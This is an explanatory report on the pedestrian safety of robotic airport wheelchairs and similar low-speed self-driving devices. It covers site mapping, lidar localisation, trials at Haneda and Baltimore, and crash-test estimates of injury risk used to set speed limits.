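# Safety of Robotic Wheelchairs and Other Low-Speed Self-Driving Devices Among Pedestrians

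## What these devices are and what keeps them from hitting people

A robotic wheelchair is a powered chair that carries one person and steers itself at about walking pace among people on foot. Airports are the best-known setting, but some hospitals use them too, and a few related vehicles run on pavements. In this report, "device" means any low-speed, self-driving vehicle that carries one person in pedestrian space. The person in the seat is the rider, who may have no control over the steering. Everyone else in the space is a pedestrian, including people in ordinary wheelchairs. No kerb or lane separates devices from pedestrians, so safety depends on what a device does when somebody walks across its path, stops in front of it or fails to notice it.

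### One ride through an airport

Staff usually help passengers start a ride. At Anchorage's airport, where the Tokyo company WHILL launched a service in April 2026, employees of a local assistance firm check that the passenger meets the mobility requirements. They then help the passenger through security and explain how to use the chair, according to WHILL. Riders must be able to walk a little, because the chair goes only as far as the gate.

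*Robotic Airport Wheelchairs Make Getting to Your Gate a Breeze*, from AARP, the American association for older people, describes the next steps at the Miami and Los Angeles airports. The rider stows a bag behind the seat, picks a language on the touchscreen and taps the departure gate. The chair follows a path the company chose beforehand and beeps to alert people nearby, while an employee monitors it remotely. The rider has nothing to do while the chair is moving, although the control panel has a pause function, according to a WHILL product sheet on the website of Japan's transport ministry. At the gate, the rider gets off, collects the bag and walks down the jetway.

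The chair detects that the rider has left and drives back to its station empty. A writer for AARP came across an empty one in a busy Miami terminal and compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner that pauses to avoid a collision and then continues on its path. A safety assessment can easily overlook this return trip. If every return trip is as long as the ride before it, the chair travels half its total distance with nobody aboard to press pause or call out a warning.

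Some airports reverse the sequence. At Singapore's Changi Airport, staff send empty chairs to meet incoming flights at the gate, and the chairs take passengers to a lounge for people with reduced mobility, according to WHILL's (2026) announcement of the service on 31 August. Connecting passengers later ride from the lounge to their next gate.

### How many there are

WHILL, the largest operator with published figures, started its first airport service at Tokyo's Haneda in 2020. *Autonomous Service*, the company's page for prospective customers, reports that its chairs had completed more than 1,000,000 rides by mid-2026 with no injury claims, and were running at 26 airports and some other facilities. On 25 August, WHILL (2026) put the service at approximately 30 hub airports and reported that 37 chairs across three terminals at Haneda carry roughly 10,000 riders a month. That works out to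 about nine rides per chair per day.

These are the company's own numbers, and some are inconsistent. WHILL (2026) reported a total of about 700,000 uses in its Paris-Orly announcement on 10 April, and more than one million when it announced a Heathrow trial on 3 June. Adding 300,000 rides in under eight weeks would have required more than fifteen airports as busy as Haneda, so the April figure was probably out of date. The Orly announcement also gives 25 airports, whereas WHILL (2026), eleven days later, gives 25 "airports and facilities", including healthcare institutions. In its Changi announcement, WHILL described a fleet of up to 18 chairs as its largest airport deployment, six days after it had counted 37 at Haneda. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the general scale of a few dozen sites and about a million rides, but they make the totals too unreliable for calculating a precise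 accident rate.

WHILL is not the only supplier. Detroit's airport has introduced chairs that Travel Tomorrow says use Blueberry Technology, and a university team has piloted its own chair at Baltimore/Washington International. New trials continue to appear. In November 2026, Boston's Logan Airport was testing autonomous wheelchairs and planned to expand the programme in 2027 (NewBostonPost, *Logan Airport Tests Self-Driving Wheelchairs and Cleaning Robots*, 2026). Zurich's airport was trying out four (Falconer, *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility*, 2026).

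Even where the service is established, it may carry only a small share of the people who need help. In 2024, during the service's early months at Miami, about 120 American Airlines passengers a day took a robotic chair, while about 2,480 a day used the airport's traditional wheelchair service, AARP reported. The share may have grown since. Shane Bogni, WHILL's vice president for North American business development, has estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of passengers who ask for assistance could benefit from a robotic chair.

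### Pavement vehicles and privately owned chairs

WHILL's airport chair works indoors on level floors, supervised by an operator. ZMP, a Tokyo robotics company, built its RakuRo for harder surroundings. The RakuRo is a single seat in a small cabin with a door, about 66 centimetres wide. ZMP's leaflet *RakuRo* gives its top speed as 6 km/h, compared with 3.5 km/h (2.2 mph) for WHILL's airport chair. The rider books by smartphone and chooses a destination on a tablet. The vehicle signals what it is about to do to passers-by with a pair of displayed eyes and a recorded voice.

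In slides for an expert committee of Japan's transport ministry, ZMP (2021) said that the National Police Agency considered the RakuRo an electric wheelchair, and that the company ran its public-road trials on that basis. One of those trials, in Himeji in 2020, carried about 400 tourists between the railway station and the castle. In October 2020 the company also opened a sharing service in the Tsukuda and Tsukishima districts of central Tokyo. Pavements are harder for a vehicle to handle than airport terminals, since the RakuRo has to climb 5-centimetre steps and 8-degree slopes and recognise traffic signals. Airport chairs routinely drive away empty after the rider gets off, but ZMP listed this as a regulatory hurdle for the RakuRo.

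The Strutt ev1c, a powered wheelchair owned by its rider, went on sale in 2026. TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* reports that the chair can drive itself from room to room in a place it has already mapped, such as the owner's home, and that everywhere else the owner steers with help from the sensors. At one level of assistance, the chair stops when there is an obstacle ahead. At the other, it steers around the obstacle in the direction the owner is pushing the joystick.

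TechRadar calls the ev1c self-driving, but its manufacturer, Strutt, does not. *Driving Smart* (2026), Strutt's guide to the chair's sensing system, tells owners that it "is not an autonomous driving system" and that they must be ready to take over at any moment, even when the chair is following a route by itself. The guide adds that the sensors may not detect a person in time if they step suddenly into the chair's path, for example in a crowd. Strutt therefore makes the rider responsible for not hitting people. An airport service cannot do this because its riders have no way to take over the steering.

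### How a device finds its way

Most of these devices sense their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to reflect back. A pulse returns from a wall three metres away in about 20 billionths of a second. By sending pulses in many directions, the sensor builds up an outline of its surroundings. Many lidars scan only a single flat plane at one height. At shin level, a person appears as two small curves and a table as four dots. Other designs, including the RakuRo's, scan in three dimensions, and cameras often supplement the lidar.

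Before service starts, somebody has to record a pre-built map, a plan of the walls and fixed objects. WHILL's staff scan the building and then draw the permitted routes on the map. *How Autonomous Wheelchairs Work*, an article in the airport trade magazine AviationPros, calls these routes "virtual railways". As the comparison suggests, a chair does not choose its own route, but WHILL describes chairs that can also steer around an obstacle.

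To follow a route, the device needs to work out where it is on the map, which is called localisation. The software looks for the position and heading at which the outline from the lidar best matches the pre-built map, and repeats this as the chair moves. Localisation can fail temporarily. For example, if someone moves a Strutt chair before its sensing system has started up, the chair cannot follow a stored route until the owner has driven it a short distance around the mapped area.

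The device's map does not include people. To avoid hitting them, the device relies on a protective zone, an area around it in which any detected object triggers obstacle braking and brings it to a stop. The rule is deliberately crude. It requires neither a map nor identification of the object, so the device brakes in the same way for a pillar, a suitcase or a child.

### The layers of protection

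Operators rely on the choice of site as the first protection, before the brake. Bogni advises airports to start by using the devices on a single level beyond security, which keeps them away from lifts and road traffic and leaves few ways for them to reach a flight of stairs. Staff can also choose routes that avoid places where people crowd together.

Low speed is the next safeguard, and it helps even when the others fail, because a pedestrian has longer to step aside and a collision is gentler. WHILL caps its airport chair slightly below 2.5 mph, which the company gives as human walking speed, and sets zones where the chair goes slower still.

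Obstacle braking is the first layer of protection that depends on the device's sensors, so it doesn't protect anything they miss. WHILL's chair has sensors facing in all directions and another for stairs, and it brakes automatically when they detect an obstacle.

The next safeguard is the stop button. WHILL fits an emergency stop button in addition to the pause function on the screen. A button works only if someone within reach sees the danger in time, which is less likely when the wheelchair drives back without a rider.

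The last layer is remote supervision. WHILL's fleet software shows staff each chair's location, its charge and whether it is working. Staff can use this to find a stuck chair, but a remote stop, in which a person elsewhere sends the chair a command to halt, is a separate function. AviationPros' *Inclusive Mobility in Airports* describes a system to "remotely supervise and control the chairs". ZMP's remote operators could take over driving a RakuRo when its automation could not handle a situation, then hand control back. Buyers need to know which of these functions a system offers, because the remote employee may be the only staff member aware of a particular chair at a given moment. This could happen at Schiphol in Amsterdam, where Schiphol (2024) planned to run ten WHILL chairs for a year with no assistant alongside.

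### Detecting, recognising and yielding

Suppose a woman with a suitcase is walking across a concourse, and a robotic wheelchair is approaching from her left. When the chair's lidar returns an outline four metres away, the chair has detected an object. Recognising her means establishing that the object is a person and that she is heading for a point directly in front of the chair. To do this, the software also has to classify the shape, track it from one moment to the next and predict where it is going.

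Even when the chair correctly predicts where a person will go, it must still decide how to respond. Yielding means slowing or waiting early enough that the other party can go first without changing course or speed. A chair that keeps rolling and stops half a metre from the woman's suitcase has avoided a collision, but she has probably had to break her stride or step around it, in which case it has not yielded. Whether it should have yielded depends on who had the right of way, which is the entitlement by law or custom to go first where two paths meet. A brake that responds to a person and a pillar in the same way cannot take that into account.

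Public descriptions of the chairs now in service focus on detection. On its customer page, WHILL promises braking "when an obstacle is detected" and says safety tests for Changi covered speed control, obstacle detection and navigation. The account of Detroit's chairs mentions obstacle detection and avoidance, and the abstract of the Baltimore/Washington pilot, in *Advanced Mobility for People With Disabilities* (2026), mentions cameras and lidar that detect objects. The Orly announcement mentions people, but only in the phrase "detecting people and obstacles", and it says the chairs respond to both in the same ways, by avoiding them, decelerating or temporarily stopping.

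Some devices may do more than detect obstacles. *CES 2026 Best of Innovation winner defines a new category*, an article in the British mobility-equipment trade magazine THIIS, says Strutt's cameras provide "semantic understanding", which normally means software that labels what an object is. WHILL's August announcement about Haneda uses the word "yield", but it describes robots making way for one another under a shared fleet-management system. This is much easier than yielding to pedestrians, because the system can directly coordinate the robots but has no connection to pedestrians. The RakuRo's eyes and voice tell people which way the vehicle is going, which may help them get out of its way.

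Deployed chairs may be able to recognise people or yield to them even if press releases and product pages don't say so. Those documents are short, and a manufacturer may have reasons to keep its software private. A chair that slows in a busy corridor could be following a speed zone on its map or responding to the people there, and a bystander would have trouble telling which. Someone who has to approve a service can ask the supplier for separate test results on each ability, and can have a colleague walk across the chair's path at an ordinary pace to see whether it yields.

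## Choosing the site, building the map and keeping position

Before anyone rides, the operator must decide where the devices may go and map that part of the building accurately enough for them to follow a route through it. Most of this work happens once, but some continues for as long as the service runs.

### Surveying and scanning the building

WHILL starts by sending staff to examine the building and watch how people behave in it. These visits can reveal problems that a floor plan doesn't show, such as a route that crosses the morning queue for a coffee shop.

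In a Japanese leaflet for facility managers, WHILL asks for passages at least 2.3 metres wide wherever two or more chairs operate, so that an outbound chair can pass a returning one. The chair in the leaflet is about 65 centimetres wide, so two side by side leave roughly a metre free. If that space is divided equally, there is a gap of about 33 centimetres between the chairs and another between each chair and the wall. A pedestrian can't walk through a gap that size, so a busy passage needs to be wider than the minimum.

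The surveyor also rules out places that the devices should never enter. The *Whiz Operational Manual*, written for a cleaning robot that follows taught routes, gives a useful starting list. It prohibits routes over slopes or steps higher than 1.5 centimetres, near reflective objects, and in places where people may suddenly jump in front of the machine. It also warns of errors around lifts, escalators, automatic doors, window glass and mirrors. A wheelchair can manage rougher floors than a cleaning robot, but the sensing problems are much the same. Laser light can pass through glass or bounce off it at an angle, so a glass wall may be missing from the scan. A lidar that scans only one horizontal plane can miss a descending staircase because its beam passes above the steps.

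The next step is to scan the site. Winnipeg's airport launched its service in December 2022. Crews there used a 3-D scanner to record the terminal's hard, fixed items, such as walls and banks of seats, according to Airport Improvement's *Winnipeg Int’l Launches Self-Driving Wheelchair Service* (2023). The airport let the team in after hours as needed. Night is a good time to scan because people moving about leave stray points on the map. *Mapping While Following* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting maps as usually incomplete and distorted.

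Mapping software can produce a bad map even in an empty building. *Anti-Degeneracy Scheme for Lidar SLAM based on Particle Filter* (2025) describes tests in real corridors 50 and 60 metres long, which were straight but appeared skewed on maps made by Gmapping, an established mapping program. In a third corridor, which ran in a loop, the two ends of the map did not meet. An operator can catch errors like these by measuring a few long distances in the building and comparing them with the map before anyone draws a route on it.

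### Drawing the routes and testing them

In Winnipeg, WHILL's technical staff created the routes by driving the chairs along them, then set the goal positions at the gates. The company's leaflet allows any number of drop-off points but only one boarding point per chair. Staff can add slow zones to the same map, for instance at a blind corner or outside a busy toilet. The operator should leave stairheads, escalators and passages that are too narrow out of the permitted area, rather than just slow the chairs there.

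Testing then has to include ordinary foot traffic. WHILL tests its chairs under live conditions and rehearses the flow of passengers with local staff. Winnipeg's airport and the company held three full trials over nearly three years. Guo and Shi (2026), in *Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities*, recommend judging a service over several weeks by how often staff have to intervene, how long recovery takes and how much maintenance the system needs. These measures reveal problems that a single successful run would not show, such as a chair that staff have to recover twice a shift.

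The map starts going out of date as soon as the service opens. Shopkeepers in Winnipeg put signs and racks of merchandise outside their stores, then took them in at closing time while the chairs were still running. "Wet floor" signs also appeared and disappeared. WHILL updates its maps and adjusts speed zones after launch. Guo and Shi warn that hospitals, where equipment moves and layouts change often, may need continual re-mapping.

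### How a device works out its position

As the device moves, the localisation software repeats two steps. It first predicts the new position from the rotation of the wheels. This prediction drifts because wheels slip and tyres wear, so the software then corrects it by comparing the latest lidar scan with the map.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single number. Let y be the estimated distance from a wall to the centre of the chair:

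Predict: y′ = y + u

Correct: y = y′ + K(z − y′)

Here u is the change in distance calculated from the wheels, and z is the distance found by matching the scan to the map. K is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the scan corrects the wheel-based prediction. A common choice is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the scan measurement, so the scan gets more weight when the prediction is less certain.

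Suppose the centre of a wheelchair follows a route 80 centimetres from a wall. The chair is 66 centimetres wide, so it extends 33 centimetres from its centre and has a clearance of 47 centimetres. A small wheel error then turns the chair 2 degrees towards the wall, but the software still calculates that it is travelling straight. After 5 metres, the chair is 17 centimetres closer to the wall and the clearance has fallen to 30 centimetres, while the software still places the chair's centre 80 centimetres from the wall.

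The scan now gives 62 centimetres, which is within a centimetre of the true value. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for the prediction and 5 for the scan, K is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. The corrected estimate is 80 + 0.8 × (62 − 80), or about 66 centimetres, which is about 3 centimetres from the true position. The chair steers back by 14 centimetres, which restores the clearance to about 44, and the next correction removes most of the remaining error.

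Without any scan to correct it, the same chair would lose all 47 centimetres in about 13.5 metres, or 14 seconds at 3.5 km/h.

A real device has to estimate two coordinates and a heading, and sometimes it has more than one plausible position. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, handle this by giving every possible position l a probability, Bel(l). The same two steps then become:

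Predict: Bel′(l) = Σ P(l | l′, a) Bel(l′), summed over every earlier position l′

Correct: Bel(l) = α P(s | l) Bel′(l)

The first line spreads the probability according to the measured movement a. The second raises it at positions where the map predicts a scan like s, and α rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. If a robot in a corridor with several identical doors detects one beside it, the probability rises next to every door. The robot has to travel further before one position becomes clearly more probable than the others.

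### When a position error is dangerous

If a chair drifts towards a wall that its lidar can detect, obstacle braking should stop it even if the software has the chair's position wrong. Position errors are more dangerous near hazards that the sensors miss, because only the map keeps the device away from them.

Rhino was a robot that guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn in the late 1990s. Its sensors could not detect the museum's glass cages, metal bars and staircases, so Fox and colleagues added them to the map used for collision avoidance. Rhino travelled more than 18 kilometres in six days, and its software caused one collision. The position error had slightly exceeded the 30-centimetre safety margin, and the robot hit an obstacle its sensors could not detect.

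This is a good reason to keep routes much further than 30 centimetres from the top of a staircase, and preferably to add a physical barrier. WHILL's chair has a stair sensor as a second defence, which Rhino lacked. A position error can also make a chair slow down too late for a slow zone, and obstacle sensors would not detect that error.

### Crowds that hide the walls

People standing around a device block its view of the walls, and the software may mistake their outlines for parts of the building. Fox and colleagues measured the effect using 4.8 hours of data from the museum robot Rhino's busiest periods, when for long stretches people corrupted more than half of the laser readings. They counted the robot as lost when its estimated position was off by more than 45 centimetres for at least 20 seconds. With ordinary localisation, it was lost 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per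 cent in the empty museum.

They then tried two filters. The distance filter discards readings that are almost certainly shorter than the map predicts, since something unmapped must be in the way. The entropy filter keeps only readings that make the current position estimate more certain. With either filter, the robot was lost only about 1 per cent of the time.

The distance filter recovered much faster than the entropy filter once the robot was lost. When the researchers altered the data as if somebody had picked Rhino up and moved it, the distance filter recovered in about four minutes on average in the crowded data. The entropy filter took about 22 minutes because it kept rejecting the readings that contradicted its wrong estimate. Buyers should therefore ask for recovery times as well as normal accuracy.

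Newer sensors and software still have trouble with crowds. In *Graph-Loc*, Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of software and map in a simulated building with long, repetitive structures. Six kept track of the robot when the building was empty, five with 5 pedestrians and two with 20. Their own method succeeded with one type of map and failed with another.

They also drove a real robot along a corridor-like route while five people walked with or around it. One of six combinations lost its position. The other five had average position errors of about 14 to 23 centimetres and maximum errors of 30 to 59 centimetres. Those maximums are close to or larger than the 33-centimetre gaps in WHILL's narrowest two-chair passage, although some of the error may have been along the corridor, which would not affect clearance.

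Zhao and colleagues found that the number of people mattered less than how long they blocked the robot's view. People who move with the robot can hide the same wall in scan after scan, while passers-by leave the walls visible most of the time. In an airport, a family walking beside the chair could therefore make it harder for the chair to keep track of its position than a larger number of people crossing its path would, and a live test should include both.

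### Moved furniture and featureless corridors

Furniture moved after the mapping scan can cause two kinds of error. A new rack in front of a wall gives shorter readings than the map predicts, and a filter like Fox and colleagues' distance filter can discard them. If a rack has been removed since the scan, the readings are longer than predicted and the filter keeps them. The mapping team should therefore have shopkeepers clear away anything movable before the scan, or erase it from the map afterwards. Fox and colleagues found that an outline of their office building's walls, without desks or chairs, was enough for localisation with the distance filter.

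A corridor that looks the same throughout causes position errors only along its length. The side walls fix the device's sideways position and heading, but the scan is identical at 20 and 25 metres along. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains this problem for tunnels and pipelines. In the notation above, K stays high across the corridor and falls to nearly zero along it. If the distance measured from the wheels is 2 per cent too high, a chair will be 1.2 metres short of its estimated position after travelling 60 metres. It keeps a safe distance from the walls but may turn too early at the end.

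The software can handle this if it detects which direction is uncertain. The method in *LiLi* (2026) uses wheel measurements for that direction and lidar for the others. Zhao and colleagues' system delays corrections in the uncertain direction until the scans contain enough information, for example when a corner comes into view.

Another approach is to give the device more to detect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Localizability-Enhanced Navigation in Dynamic Human Environments* (2023), a robot learned to stay near the sofas on one side of an 80-metre space because the other side was a glass wall. This works only while the sofas stay in place. *Robust Onboard Localization in Changing Environments Exploiting Text Spotting* (2022) describes a robot that uses a camera to read room numbers, which rarely move, when the layout has changed or the robot has lost its position.

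Ceilings are also useful for keeping position, because crowds don't hide them. The wheelchair in *Autonomous Self Driving Wheelchair* (2025), a University of Washington student project, follows lines on the ceiling and turns when it detects printed tags. Its lidar sits 2 metres above the floor. A level scan at that height would pass over most people's heads and reach the walls, but the chair would need other sensors to detect the people.

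Commercial systems may also use markers. In Winnipeg, WHILL supplied floor stickers, including location markers that help a chair establish its position, although the company states in its product sheet that the service needs no additional infrastructure in the building. Even if stickers don't count as infrastructure, someone has to make sure that cleaners don't remove them and that nobody parks a trolley on them.

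### What a device should do when it is unsure

A simple rule is to compare the uncertainty of the position estimate with the space available. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, three standard deviations cover nearly all errors and take up 15 of the 47 centimetres in the example above. If it grows to 15 centimetres, they take up 45, leaving a margin of only 2. The device should slow down as the uncertainty grows and stop before the margin runs out.

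This rule fails if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong position, as it did with the entropy filter. The device therefore needs a second check, such as the share of laser readings that agree with the map or a marker at a known position. Guo and Shi also list outward signs of trouble, including repeated turning on the spot and a long period without progress.

After stopping, the device has to help somebody get it going again. Staff who worked with Moxi, a robot at the ChristianaCare hospitals in Delaware, told Guo and Shi that when it lost its position, it could turn on the spot repeatedly until engineers rescued it. Guo and Shi recommend a plain message such as "localization lost" or "path blocked", along with recovery steps that nearby staff can carry out without special training. A blocked chair may need only a clear path, while a lost one should not move by itself until staff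 have confirmed its position. Getting the device moving again is more urgent for a wheelchair than for a delivery robot, because the rider may be unable to walk the rest of the way.

### The Haneda trials

Poor localisation was the main problem in WHILL's first passenger trials, which took place at Tokyo's Haneda airport, where Panasonic had tested automatic braking in 2018. Passengers boarded near the security checkpoint in Terminal 1 and travelled to gates 3 to 7. Japan Airlines and WHILL's *羽田空港における自動運転車いす導入* (2020), a set of slides about introducing the chairs at Haneda, summarises the results:

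| Trial | Passengers | Journey to the gate | Return | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 November 2019 | 27 | Passenger steered | Self-driving | Inaccurate localisation reduced the success rate and speed of returns |
| 30 January–2 February 2020 | 101 | Passenger steered | Self-driving | Returns often failed from certain starting points |
| 25 May–5 June 2020 | 74 | Self-driving | Self-driving | Accuracy had improved greatly, and the earlier problems were largely solved |

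Only the 74 passengers in the third trial rode in a chair that was driving itself. In the first two trials, the chair drove itself only after the passenger had got off. The operators had planned to let passengers steer to the gate, but switched to full self-driving because of the pandemic.

The slides don't give success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Conditions may also have been easier in the third trial. It had about 6 passengers a day, compared with 25 in the second, which probably means the terminal was much quieter in the early months of the pandemic. Localisation probably did improve, since the service opened that June and kept running, but we can't tell from the trial how well the chairs would have worked in a normal crowd.

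After the launch, Japan Airlines and WHILL were reporting by December 2020 that people sometimes gathered on the route at busy times and made the chairs stop or run late. Better localisation could not fix this, because the chairs were already locating themselves correctly but had no clear path. The operators were discussing dedicated lanes with the company that runs the terminal.

A dedicated lane would keep people from standing on the route, if they respected it. It would also take floor space in the busiest parts of the terminal, where the chairs most need a lane, and pedestrians would still have to cross it to reach the gates and shops. Winnipeg uses a milder version, floor stickers that show where the chairs drive. Airport Improvement gives no figures on whether people keep off the marked path, but an operator could easily find out by counting how often the chairs stop in the week before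 and the week after laying the stickers.

### The Baltimore/Washington pilot

A team at Morgan State University in Baltimore took a different approach to localisation, relying partly on printed codes. The team added cameras, lidar and a small computer to an ordinary powered wheelchair. The project's final report, *Advanced Mobility for People With Disabilities*, covers November 2024 to October 2025.

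A passenger requests a chair by scanning a QR code at a designated pickup area, which identifies the exact location. The passenger then logs in through a phone app, confirms their identity when the chair arrives and chooses a destination, and the chair follows a predefined route. WMAR, a local television station, reported that the chair also follows "QR coded tracks", but the final report mentions codes only at the designated areas. BMORENews, a Baltimore news site, reported that the pilot had grown from one chair to three and that the design was in its fourth version.

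After simulation and controlled tests, the team demonstrated the chair publicly at the airport. Morgan State University (2025) announced the demonstration on 31 July. The chair carried a passenger from a terminal entrance to a ticket counter and through a security checkpoint. Student operators supervised it and sent commands from a phone. AfroTech's *Morgan State University Unveils Autonomous Wheelchair Technology* gives its speed as 2.5 to 4 mph, which is faster than WHILL's airport chair.

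The demonstration showed that a chair could pass through a checkpoint, a part of the airport that many services avoid, but it showed much less about reliability. The report's abstract mentions a fully autonomous mode and a journey to a gate, but the body documents only the supervised trip on a predefined route, ending with the checkpoint. The researchers acknowledge that the report contains no navigation error rates, times saved or satisfaction scores. The chair also had problems establishing its starting position from the QR codes during testing, and the team's recommendations include better initialisation and error recovery. Around the time of the demonstration, The Baltimore Banner reported that a true rollout was at least a year or two away, and that the researchers saw the chair as supplementing airport attendants, not completely replacing them.

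### What a bounded site costs

Almost every precaution described so far depends on limiting where the device goes. Guo and Shi argue that deployed wheelchairs are reliable because they stay within a prepared area and travel to fixed destinations. This is plausible because a small area is easier to map and test, and its map is easier to keep up to date. But their evidence is mainly examples such as WHILL's service, and nobody has compared the same device on bounded and unbounded routes.

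The chair covers only the simplest part of the journey, and staff handle the rest. In Detroit, employees escort passengers from security to a loading area and explain how to use the chair, according to AviationPros' *DTW Expands Autonomous Wheelchair Pilot in Evans Terminal*. In Anchorage, passengers transfer to the robotic chair after security, Travel Tomorrow reports. Transferring takes effort for people who already have difficulty walking, and escorting them uses some of the staff time the chair was supposed to save.

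Boundaries and fixed destinations cause more problems in hospitals. Guo and Shi describe wheelchairs stalling at doors that require a badge and failing to summon lifts. A fixed destination may also get a patient to the right room but not beside the particular chair where they need to be. Removing the boundaries would solve some of these problems but would bring the device closer to stairs, lift doors and unmapped equipment.

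For a new service, the bounded route is the better choice, because staff can cover the rest of the journey more safely than an untested device can. The route can be extended later. Winnipeg's chairs first ran only from the security checkpoint to the gates, and then from the check-in counters through security. They still could not use lifts in early 2023, when WHILL was discussing the requirements for an upgrade with the airport and its lift contractors. WHILL's product sheet now lists a lift connection as possible. An operator who adds one should treat it as a new site, with its own survey, map and live trial.

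## Setting a speed limit from the injuries a collision causes

Once the routes are drawn, the operator must set a speed limit for the devices. To base the limit on harm, the operator chooses whom to protect and how much risk of injury to accept, then finds the impact speed at which the risk reaches that level. The operator then subtracts the speed at which the pedestrian may be moving to get the limit.

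Governments have often based speed limits on walking pace. Singapore, for example, limits mobility scooters and similar aids to 6 km/h. When a member of parliament asked whether the advisers behind this limit had considered the scientific literature, Baey (2026), in *Round Up Speech by Minister of State for Transport Baey Yam Keng*, replied that the primary consideration was to match a brisk walking speed, and that many other jurisdictions use 6 km/h for the same reason. Walking pace may be a sensible limit, but being hit by a 140-kilogram chair is different from being hit by another walker at the same speed.

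### Why energy is a poor guide to injury

The kinetic energy of a moving device is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 60 kg chair with an 80 kg rider has a mass of 140 kg. At 2.2 mph (0.983 m/s), the top speed WHILL gives for its airport chair, the kinetic energy is about 68 joules. At 6 km/h (1.667 m/s), it is about 195 joules, nearly three times as much for a speed 1.7 times as high.

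Brakes have to absorb all of that energy, but a pedestrian usually doesn't. When a chair hits someone who is free to move, it keeps rolling and retains most of its energy. The part available to deform the two bodies is:

E꜀ = ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

Suppose the chair strikes a small child's head, which weighs 2.7 kg, and the head can move independently of the body. Then μ is 2.65 kg, and at 2.2 mph E꜀ is only about 1.3 of the 68 joules. If the child's back is against a wall, however, the child cannot be pushed backward, and the child and the chair may have to absorb all 68 joules between them. A route close to walls or seating therefore needs a lower speed than E꜀ alone would suggest.

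Injury also depends on the shape of the part that hits the person. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes impacts on surrogates for the human hand by robots with effective masses of 3 to 9 kg. In one series, at speeds below 1 m/s, it puts the probability of one class of injury at 25 per cent for one impactor shape and zero for another. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also lists the body region and the person's capacity to recoil as factors. On a wheelchair, the exposed edge of a metal footplate could do more damage than a broad bumper at the same speed.

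### The crash tests

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) provides the most direct evidence, from 19 impacts at an official car crash-test centre in Biel, Switzerland. The tests used Qolo, a mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities, which weighed 60 kg empty and 133 kg with an adult dummy aboard. A rail system drove it across concrete at a constant speed, and it struck the target dummy with a flat nylon plate.

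The child dummy weighed 15 kg and stood about 1.05 metres tall, about the size of a child aged three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man, 1.8 metres tall and 81.5 kg. The loaded device hit the child dummy's head, chest and lower legs and the adult dummy's lower legs, at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s (2.2, 3.3 and 6.9 mph). The empty device hit only the child dummy's chest. The lowest test speed, 1.0 m/s, is almost exactly the top speed of WHILL's chair.

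The researchers converted the readings into probabilities of injury, graded on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe). AIS2+ means a moderate injury or worse, such as a broken shin, and AIS3+ means a serious injury or worse. Each part of the body has its own measure.

For the head, they used the head injury criterion:

HIC15 = the largest value of T × ā^2.5

Here T is a length of time in seconds, up to 0.015 (15 milliseconds), and ā is the head's average acceleration over that time, in multiples of gravity (g). The power of 2.5 gives a short, violent jolt more weight than a longer, gentler one. A HIC15 of 500 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of serious injury for a small child, and a HIC15 of 700 corresponds to the same risk for an adult.

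For the chest, the measure is D, the number of millimetres by which the blow compresses it:

p(AIS3+) = 1 / (1 + exp[10.5456 − 1.568 (D/0.44)^0.4612])

For the shin, the revised tibia index adds the compression force along the bone, F, in kilonewtons, to the bending moment, M, in newton-metres:

RTI = F/12 + M/240

A further formula turns this index into a probability of moderate injury. Paez-Granados and Billard's supplement gives the results:

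| Impact speed | Child's head, 133 kg device (serious) | Child's chest, 60 kg device (serious) | Child's chest, 133 kg device (serious) | Adult's shin, 133 kg device (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14.0% | 32.4% | 50.8% | 33.2% |

At 3.1 m/s, the child also had an estimated 20 per cent risk of serious neck injury. The child's shins took a force of up to 2.19 kilonewtons, but there is no accepted way to convert that force into a risk of injury for children.

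The chest injury risk of about 50 per cent is less certain than it looks. It comes from one impact that compressed the dummy's chest by 27.6 millimetres. A second impact, slightly faster at 3.2 m/s, compressed it by only 25.3 millimetres, which gives a risk of 40 per cent. The choice of formula changes the estimate even more. Paez-Granados and Billard chose a stricter conversion based on airbag impacts. Reference values from seat-belt tests put a 20 per cent risk at 33 millimetres, which would place both impacts below 20 per cent. With either formula, the risk is far too high for a service that runs among families.

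### Shin fractures at low speed

Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s brings the risk of injury under 5 per cent. This is true of serious injuries to the child's head, neck and chest from the blow itself, but not of injuries to the adult's shin, where the estimated risk of a moderate injury was 7.7 per cent at 1.0 m/s and 14.9 per cent at 1.5 m/s. A broken shin ranks as moderate because the injury scale is designed around threats to life, but an older person who breaks one may never walk as well again.

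The supplement also includes a newer shin index, which gives a risk of about zero at both lower speeds, even for 70-year-olds. However, that index is based only on compression along the bone. A bumper hits the shin from the front or side and bends it, so the revised tibia index, which includes bending, is the better guide here. Its results still depend on formulas from car-crash research, and only one adult impact was tested at each of the lower speeds. The three adult impacts at 3.1 m/s gave risks of 22, 33 and 33 per cent.

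The adult dummy represents a fairly sturdy pedestrian. According to the paper, women over 70 have 1.89 times the baseline risk of a shin fracture. Applying that multiplier to the 1.0 m/s result gives a risk of about 14 per cent, but this figure is rough because the multiplier comes from the compression index.

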